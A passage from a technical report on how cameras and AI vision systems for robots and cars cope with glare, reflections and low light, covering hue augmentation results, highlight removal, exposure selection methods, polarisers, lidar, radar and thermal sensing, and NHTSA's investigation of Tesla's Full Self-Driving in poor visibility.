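| SmolVLA, no augmentation | 78.8% | 21.3% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, any hue | 48.8% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% | 67.5% |
| π0.5, no augmentation | 47.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| π0.5, any hue | 40.0% | 47.5% | 77.5% |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 51.3% | 55.0% | 77.5% |

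With augmentation over all hues, SmolVLA succeeded in 39 of the 80 trials under normal light and grasped the wrong ball in 37, about what random choice would produce. The augmentation shifts both hues by the same amount, so blue always stays 240° ahead of red. The policy could have learned to tell the balls apart by this difference, but evidently it did not.

ChromaGuard solved the problem for SmolVLA but not for π0.5. Even without augmentation, π0.5 succeeded in 38 trials and took the wrong ball in 35, so it had little colour sensitivity for ChromaGuard to preserve. The drop in its success rate from 47.5% to 40.0% could also be due to chance. The researchers suspect that π0.5's weak colour sensitivity comes from its earlier training.

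The harmful setting was extreme compared with the training software's default, which shifts hue by at most 18° in either direction. The paper did not test that smaller shift, so its results are not a reason to avoid all hue changes. Wide variation in the other properties was useful. A version of ChromaGuard with narrower ranges for brightness and saturation scored only 45.0% under the harmful light.

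### Removing highlights from an image

Instead of preparing a model for highlights, a developer can try to remove them first. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards High-Quality Specular Highlight Removal by Leveraging Large-Scale Synthetic Data*, start from the equation

image = albedo × shading + highlight

One network estimates the albedo and another the shading. Multiplying the two gives a first version of the image without highlights. A third network corrects errors in this version, such as distorted colours, and a fourth matches its overall tone to the original photograph.

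Training such networks requires pairs of images with and without highlights, which are hard to photograph. Fu and colleagues therefore rendered 117,000 training images of 1,300 digital objects. *UnReflectAnything* adds artificial highlights to ordinary photographs instead. It estimates the shape of the scene, places a virtual lamp at random and calculates the highlight with the Blinn-Phong model. The network then learns to recover the original photograph.

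Tests on rendered images can make highlight removal look easier than it is. One older method, based on the dichromatic model, had a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range on Fu and colleagues' rendered images, but 26% and 28% on two sets of real photographs. The rendered images follow the method's assumptions exactly, while real scenes contain white surfaces and complicated textures. The new method's errors were about 4% on the rendered images and 5% and 7% on the photographs.

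Clipped highlights are harder to remove. Suppose a label has white paper with a pixel value of 0.6 and black print with a value of 0.1, and a highlight adds 1.2 to both. The sums are 1.8 and 1.3, but the camera records both as 1, its maximum. Subtracting the highlight's exact strength would then give −0.2 for both paper and print. A program can only fill the area with something plausible, based on the surroundings and on similar images from its training. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor earlier ones can recover the detail under large, strong highlights.

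Plausible filled-in pixels may be good enough for a photograph, but they could hide a scratch from an inspection system or show a smooth surface where a robot needs to find a screw hole.

### Does removal help a moving camera?

Video can reduce the guesswork in filling in a highlight, because the highlight moves with the camera and an earlier frame may show what it now covers. Daher, Vasconcelos and Stoyanov (2022) applied this to endoscopy, where a lamp beside the camera produces many highlights on wet tissue. Their network fills in each highlight using the rest of the frame and other frames of the video. To train it, they covered visible tissue with highlight-shaped patches, so they knew what the network should fill in.

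In a test of this kind, the typical error was 10.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, compared with 10.6 for a version that used only single frames. Using the other frames reduced the error only slightly, but it restored some blood vessels that the single-frame version blurred.

The researchers then tested whether removing highlights helped a program work out how the camera had moved. They used 715 pairs of frames showing pig tissue, and knew the camera's true movement from the robot that held it. One method of estimating the movement matched distinctive points between the two frames, and the other used optical flow, which estimates the movement of every pixel.

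| Average error | Original frames | Highlights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, from matched points | 6.64° | 4.64° |
| Direction of travel, from matched points | 65.6° | 57.3° |
| Rotation, from optical flow | 3.14° | 3.19° |
| Direction of travel, from optical flow | 38.2° | 37.5° |

With matched points, removing highlights reduced the average rotation error by 30%, but the median improvement was only 0.06°. Removal mainly prevented a few very large errors, and it increased the rotation error by at least 0.45° in a quarter of the frame pairs. It hardly helped optical flow, which gave a smaller rotation error on the original frames than matched points did after removal. Changing the matching method therefore helped more than cleaning the images. Daher and colleagues suggest that optical flow supplies so many matches that the program can discard the false ones by itself.

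Removing the highlights also improved stereo matching, but by less than a tenth of a pixel on average. The network was trained on human endoscopy videos, so it might do better on similar videos than on pig tissue.

Later work does not settle whether removing highlights helps. *UnReflectAnything* reports competitive matching results on surgical video, but compares them only with results from other removal methods, not from untouched images. *SuperPoint-E* (2026) trains a detector to choose points outside highlights instead of removing them. Only 6% to 7% of the points in its 3D reconstructions lay on reflections, the lowest share of any method tested. But its error in estimating the camera's path was 4.66 mm, slightly higher than the 4.61 mm for SIFT, a much older detector.

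### Brightening dark images

Low-light enhancement brightens an image, often with a network that also reduces noise. It can bring pixel values closer to those in the training data, but it cannot restore detail that the camera recorded as black.

The same correction can damage an image that was already bright enough. Suppose a program replaces each pixel value with its square root. Two dark values of 0.04 and 0.09 become 0.2 and 0.3, which doubles the difference between them. Two bright values of 0.64 and 0.81 become 0.8 and 0.9, so their difference shrinks from 0.17 to 0.1, which would make a pale object on a pale table harder to see.

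Applying the correction only to dark images is safer, but average brightness is a poor guide to which images need it. Suppose a well-lit black workbench with a pixel value of 0.1 fills 90% of the frame, and a white label with a value of 0.8 fills the rest. The average is 0.17, so a program that aims for an average of 0.4 would multiply every value by about 2.4. Both the label and the grey print on it, which has a value of 0.5, would exceed the maximum of 1 and be clipped to it, so the print would disappear.

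## Better sensing, and detecting when the camera cannot see

Software cannot restore detail that the sensor never recorded, so it is often better to improve the measurement. Changing the camera's settings is the cheapest option. Filters, lamps and other kinds of sensor cost more, and each fails in some conditions, so a system also needs a way to detect when it cannot see.

### Choosing camera settings for the model

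Camera makers design automatic exposure to produce images that look right to people. Baek and colleagues, who built ImageNet-ES Diverse, developed a method called Lens that chooses the settings to suit a particular classifier instead. It works in four steps:

1. The camera photographs the scene with several combinations of gain, exposure time and aperture.
2. The classifier processes all the photographs together and gives each category c a score z_c.
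3. Lens turns each photograph's scores into probabilities and takes the highest one as the classifier's confidence:

   confidence = largest value of exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

4. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence and uses the classifier's answer for it.

Suppose a classifier with three categories gives the scores 2, 1 and 0 for a dark photograph and 4, 1 and 0 for a brighter one. The classifier's confidence is 67% for the first and 94% for the second, so Lens picks the second. Lens needs no correct labels and does not change the classifier.

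The table shows accuracy on the prints in ImageNet-ES Diverse. The best single setting is the same as in the earlier comparison, and finding it required the correct labels.

| Classifier | Parameters | Automatic exposure | Best single setting | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 17.6% | 38.2% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 million | 33.6% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 45.5% | 74.6% | 74.4% |
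| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 62.8% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Average of 12 classifiers | | 34.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% |

EfficientNet-B3 with Lens scored 10 points higher than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 50 times as many parameters. A better model still helped when the settings were better, as OpenCLIP-h with Lens scored another 19 points higher.

Lens beat the best single setting by only 1.5 points on the prints, but by 12 points (85.6% against 73.4%) on the photographs of a screen. Most of its gain on the prints therefore came from avoiding automatic exposure. Yuan and colleagues found that automatic exposure can do much better on the same pictures, so Lens might gain much less over a camera that exposes the scene well.

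Some photographs that Lens chose looked too dark or too bright to people. A ResNet-50 trained with augmentation correctly identified 64% to 67% of these photographs under three of the six lighting set-ups, compared with 20% to 49% of those taken with automatic exposure or with settings that suit people. An engineer who adjusts a robot's camera by eye may therefore choose the wrong settings for its model.

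### The time cost of extra photographs

Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds per scene. Baek and colleagues tried to shorten this by using fewer or faster settings, with these results for ResNet-18, a small classifier:

| Photographs per scene | Capture time | Accuracy, screen | Accuracy, prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with automatic exposure | | 39.2% | 13.1% |
| All 27 settings | 2.41 s | 73.8% | 34.6% |
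| 6 random settings | 0.53 s | 73.4% | 26.9% |
| 18 settings with the shortest exposures | 0.16 s | 73.7% | 25.1% |

The fastest version lost almost no accuracy on the screen but more than a quarter of its accuracy on the prints. Unlike a screen, a dimly lit print often needs a long exposure.

The capture times match the sums of the exposure times, so they appear to exclude the time a camera needs to change its settings and read out each image. A camera limited to 30 frames per second would need at least 0.6 seconds to take 18 photographs. In that time, a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 12 centimetres, and a car at 108 km/h travels 18 metres.

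### Combining several photographs

Lens can pick a bad photograph if the classifier is confident but wrong. Im and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in a method for vision-language models, first released in December 2025. Their method, MVP, compares the numbers inside CLIP's image encoder with those that ordinary ImageNet pictures produce. For photograph i, it calculates

score = −(1/L) × sum over layers of (‖μᵢ − μₛ‖² + ‖σᵢ² − σₛ²‖²)

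Here L is the number of layers, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of the photograph's features in a layer, and μₛ and σₛ² are the values for the ImageNet pictures. A score near zero means that the encoder responds to the photograph much as it does to an ordinary picture. MVP keeps the photographs with the highest scores, makes digitally altered copies of each and discards the copies for which CLIP's predictions are least certain. It then chooses the answer by a vote over the predictions for the remaining copies.

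CLIP's accuracy on the prints was 37.7% with automatic exposure, 61.1% with Lens and 67.3% with MVP. On the screen, the figures were 49.0%, 82.5% and 87.9%. Methods that adapted the model to images taken with automatic exposure reached at most 41.7% on the prints. With only six photographs per scene, MVP still scored 63.8% on the prints and 86.7% on the screen.

When using all 27 photographs, both Lens and MVP took about four times as long as automatic exposure, including capture and calculation. Im and colleagues recommend their approach for static scenes where precision matters, such as inspection and computer-assisted surgery. A robot arm could also use it before starting to move.

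### Multiple exposures

High-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging combines photographs taken at different exposures. Suppose a camera takes one photograph at the normal exposure and another at a sixteenth of it, which extends the range by four stops. In the overexposed picture of the plastic casing described earlier, two points in the highlight had true values of 3.56 and 1.84, but both clipped at 1. The shorter exposure records them as 0.22 and 0.12. A program can multiply these by 16 to recover the difference, and take the dark areas from the longer exposure, where they contain less noise.

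If the exposures follow one another, anything that moves between them appears in two places. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. Some sensors avoid this by placing more and less sensitive pixels side by side. Short exposures can also miss LED traffic lights, many of which flash too quickly for people to notice. If a light is on for 3 milliseconds out of every 10, an exposure of 1 millisecond misses it completely about 60% of the time.

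HDR imaging reduces clipping but doesn't change the light reaching the camera, so highlights still move across surfaces and a mirror still shows a second block. Stray light in the lens also limits how much HDR helps.

### Polarising filters

A polarising filter can remove some reflections before they reach the sensor. Light waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, and sunlight contains an equal mixture of all such vibrations. When sunlight reflects off a horizontal road or varnished table, the reflected light vibrates mostly horizontally. The light that the material scatters diffusely, which gives the surface its colour, remains mostly mixed. A filter that passes only vertical vibrations therefore blocks more of the reflection than of the surface's colour.

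How well this works depends on the angle. For a material with a refractive index of 1.5, typical of glass and many plastics, Fresnel's equations give the following values:

| Angle from the normal | Reflected light without the filter | Reflected light with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 56° | 7.4% | Almost 0% |
| 80° | 38.8% | 11.8% |

The filter also blocks half of the diffuse light from the road itself. When the sun is 10 degrees above a flat road, an incidence angle of 80 degrees, the filter therefore reduces the glare relative to that diffuse light by only about 39%. The lane markings become easier to see, but much of the streak remains.

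Metals polarise reflected light much less, so a polarising filter removes little of the reflection from a steel bowl or an ordinary mirror. A fixed filter also works poorly on a wrist camera, because the arm keeps changing the camera's angle to the surface. Some sensors solve this with tiny filters in four orientations over neighbouring pixels, so a program can calculate how strongly the light is polarised and in which direction. These filters block about half the light, and the image loses some fine detail.

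### Lamps the system controls

A robot can carry a lamp and compare one image taken with the lamp on with another taken with it off:

light from the lamp = image with the lamp on − image with the lamp off

Suppose that with a lamp off, a sunlit part of a table has a pixel value of 0.5 and a shaded part has a value of 0.1. If turning the lamp on adds 0.2 to both, the values become 0.7 and 0.3. Subtracting the lamp-off image from the lamp-on image leaves 0.2 everywhere, so the edge of the shadow disappears. This works only if the values are taken before gamma encoding, the exposure is fixed and the scene does not move between the images.

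The method fails in strong sunlight even when no pixels saturate. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons from the sun and 100 from the lamp, the random variation in the difference between the lamp-on and lamp-off images is √(10,100 + 10,000), or about 142 photons, which is more than the lamp's 100. The lamp's light also weakens quickly with distance, so the method works better on a robot gripper than on a car.

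The lamp creates its own highlights, but engineers can suppress them by putting one polarising filter on the lamp and another, turned 90 degrees, on the camera. A direct reflection of the lamp largely keeps its polarisation, so the second filter blocks most of it, while about half of the diffuse light gets through. This works on metal too, but clean metal has almost no diffuse reflection, so it looks nearly black. The filters do not remove reflections of windows or other lamps.

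Factories can control lighting more fully by enclosing the inspection station. Few homes or roads allow that.

### Lidar, radar and thermal cameras

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Because it supplies its own light, it works in darkness, and shadows do not change the distances it measures. Like other depth sensors, it has difficulty with mirrors and glass, and a wet road can reflect its pulses away from the car.

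Fog affects lidar at least as much as a camera, because the pulse has to cross the fog twice. The fraction of light that travels a distance d without being scattered or absorbed is

exp(−αd)

where α describes how dense the fog is. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, α is about 0.06 per metre. Only 5% of the light from a car 50 metres ahead reaches a camera directly, and only 0.25% of a lidar pulse survives the return trip. The sensor can still separate the car from the fog by the arrival time if the echo is strong enough.

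Car radars typically use radio waves at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so they scatter little of the signal, and sunlight does not interfere with it. Radar also uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching.

Radar's main weakness is poor detail. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. With a 10-centimetre antenna, this is about 2.2 degrees, or 3.9 metres at a distance of 100 metres. That is wider than a traffic lane, so such a radar may not show whether a stopped car is in the lane or beside it. High-resolution radars use larger antenna arrays, but no radar can detect painted lane markings or the colour of a traffic light. Metal barriers can also reflect radio waves so that objects appear where there are none.

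Thermal cameras record infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. The amount is proportional to εT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvins and ε is a property of the surface between 0 and 1. A person whose clothing is at 30 °C emits about 31% more than a road at 10 °C, by day or night. On a summer evening when the road is also at 30 °C, this difference disappears. Polished metal has a low ε and mostly reflects the heat of its surroundings, so a steel bowl shows reflections in thermal images too. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so a car's thermal camera has to sit outside the windscreen.

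### Missed alarms and false alarms

Any of these sensors can fail, so a robot or car needs a warning when its input becomes unreliable. The system can miss an alarm, giving no warning when the input is too degraded for the task, or raise a false alarm when it could have continued safely. Lowering the warning threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

Even a good detector can give more false alarms than real ones. Suppose glare blinds a car's cameras for one minute in every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of the bad minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms, because only about 9% of them are real.

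The share of clipped pixels is one simple warning sign, although a harmless white van can also cause clipping. A model's confidence is another, and tests of Lens suggest that it can be more useful than methods designed to detect OOD inputs. When Baek and colleagues replaced confidence with each of four such methods, ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen photographs fell from 73.8% to between 47.2% and 53.4%. They explain that the OOD methods are better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object than changes in image quality. But they warn that poorly calibrated models can be overconfident, and a sharp reflection in a mirror may produce a wrong prediction with high confidence.

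A detector's confidence score is little help when glare hides an object completely. If a planner receives a list of detected vehicles, a hidden car is missing from the list, and the planner cannot distinguish this from an empty road. The system also has to check whether it could have seen a car there.

### How early a warning must come

A car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle that its cameras cannot see. The driver needs 2.5 seconds to understand a warning and brake, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second. Its braking distance is

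30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

During the 2.5 seconds before braking, the car covers another 75 metres. The table shows what happens with different amounts of warning.

| Warning before impact at full speed | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | None | Impact at 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 15 m | Impact at 95 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 45 m | Impact at 59 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 75 m | Stops 11 m short |

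A detector that works perfectly but responds only one second before impact doesn't help the driver. Detecting the hazard about 2.1 seconds before impact is enough if the car brakes by itself immediately, but a sudden stop is dangerous when drivers behind are also facing the sun.

Slowing down as visibility falls is safer. If the cameras can see 40 metres ahead and the car takes half a second to start braking by itself, it can stop within that distance from about 73 km/h. If it depends on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds, the limit is about 43 km/h. Stopping a robot arm is easier. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels only 2 centimetres in the tenth of a second a detector takes to respond, and it can usually stop without endangering anyone.

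### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gives adequate warnings in poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

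NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began developing an update to its detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. The analysis suggests that the update would not have helped in the other six.

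NHTSA groups glare with fog and airborne dust and does not say how many crashes involved each. The public record also has no figure for how far cars drove with FSD in such conditions, so it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate or compare it with that of human drivers. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to crashes being under-reported.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The larger figure includes newer model years and does not mean the agency has found a defect in all these cars. NHTSA also said it would examine six more recent incidents that might be related. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains that if the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force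 one.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. It also requested the numbers of missed and false detections, and how far away FSD can detect objects in glare, fog and smoke. It asked, too, about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The change may make false alerts less annoying, but drivers may also take longer to notice real ones.

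Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The investigation still appeared to be open as of 5 December 2026.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with the radar then available. But he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", and said no such radar existed at the time. Electrek disputes this and says high-resolution radar is now widely available.

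Musk's argument can be correct if the system combines the sensors badly. Suppose a camera's distance estimate has a typical error of 1 metre and a radar's has a typical error of 3 metres, and the errors are independent. If the system gives the camera a weight w and the radar the rest, the combined error is

√[w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 3²]

Weighting the camera and radar equally gives an error of 1.6 metres, which is worse than the camera alone. The best weights, 90% for the camera and 10% for the radar, give an error of 0.95 metres, which is only slightly better than the camera alone.

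Radar becomes much more valuable when the camera fails. If glare raises the camera's typical error to 20 metres, combining the two sensors with the best weights gives an error of about 3 metres, while keeping the old weights gives about 18 metres. A second sensor therefore helps most when the system can detect that the first has degraded.

Combining sensors is harder than averaging their distance readings, because a radar may register a bridge as an obstacle. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects something will miss fewer obstacles but brake unnecessarily more often.

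NHTSA has asked for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests that some people at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the title alone is weak evidence of how large that benefit was.

On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In its July letter, the agency asked for a technical description and test results.

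If photon counting means giving the model the sensor's values before the camera's usual processing, it could preserve differences that tone mapping or rounding would remove. It could not recover values that clipped in the sensor, and even a perfect count contains shot noise. Suppose stray light adds 100,000 photons to every pixel, and a dark car differs from the road by 200 photons per pixel. The shot noise at each pixel is about 316 photons, so one pixel cannot reveal the car. Averaging 25 pixels reduces the noise to about 63 photons, which makes the car detectable if it covers enough of the image. The method could therefore help considerably with some glare, but the claim that it "eliminates" glare needs published tests.

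### Waymo's case for several kinds of sensor

Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar together. Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar in its sixth-generation system provide a backup where a camera's view is limited. It also says the cameras now have a wider dynamic range, better sensitivity in low light and built-in cleaning.

In a talk quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued that a driverless system with weak sensing stops getting safer before it becomes much safer than people. He accepted that people drive using their eyes, and called cameras alone a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance.

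While training its models, Waymo found that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). This is more direct evidence than the general argument, but Waymo builds its models and cars around these sensors. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo promotes favour its own strengths. A fairer test would use a model developed for each design's sensors and send both designs through the same glare, fog and dust.

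Adding sensors also helps less than their number suggests, because the same conditions can make several of them fail. A camera that misses 1% of obstacles and a lidar that misses 2% would both miss only 0.02% of obstacles if their failures were independent. But in dense fog both may fail at once, and only the radar still has a good signal.

With a driver assistance system, the driver is the backup for the cameras. Low sun can dazzle both at once, and a driver who has been relying on the system may not be watching closely when the alert comes.
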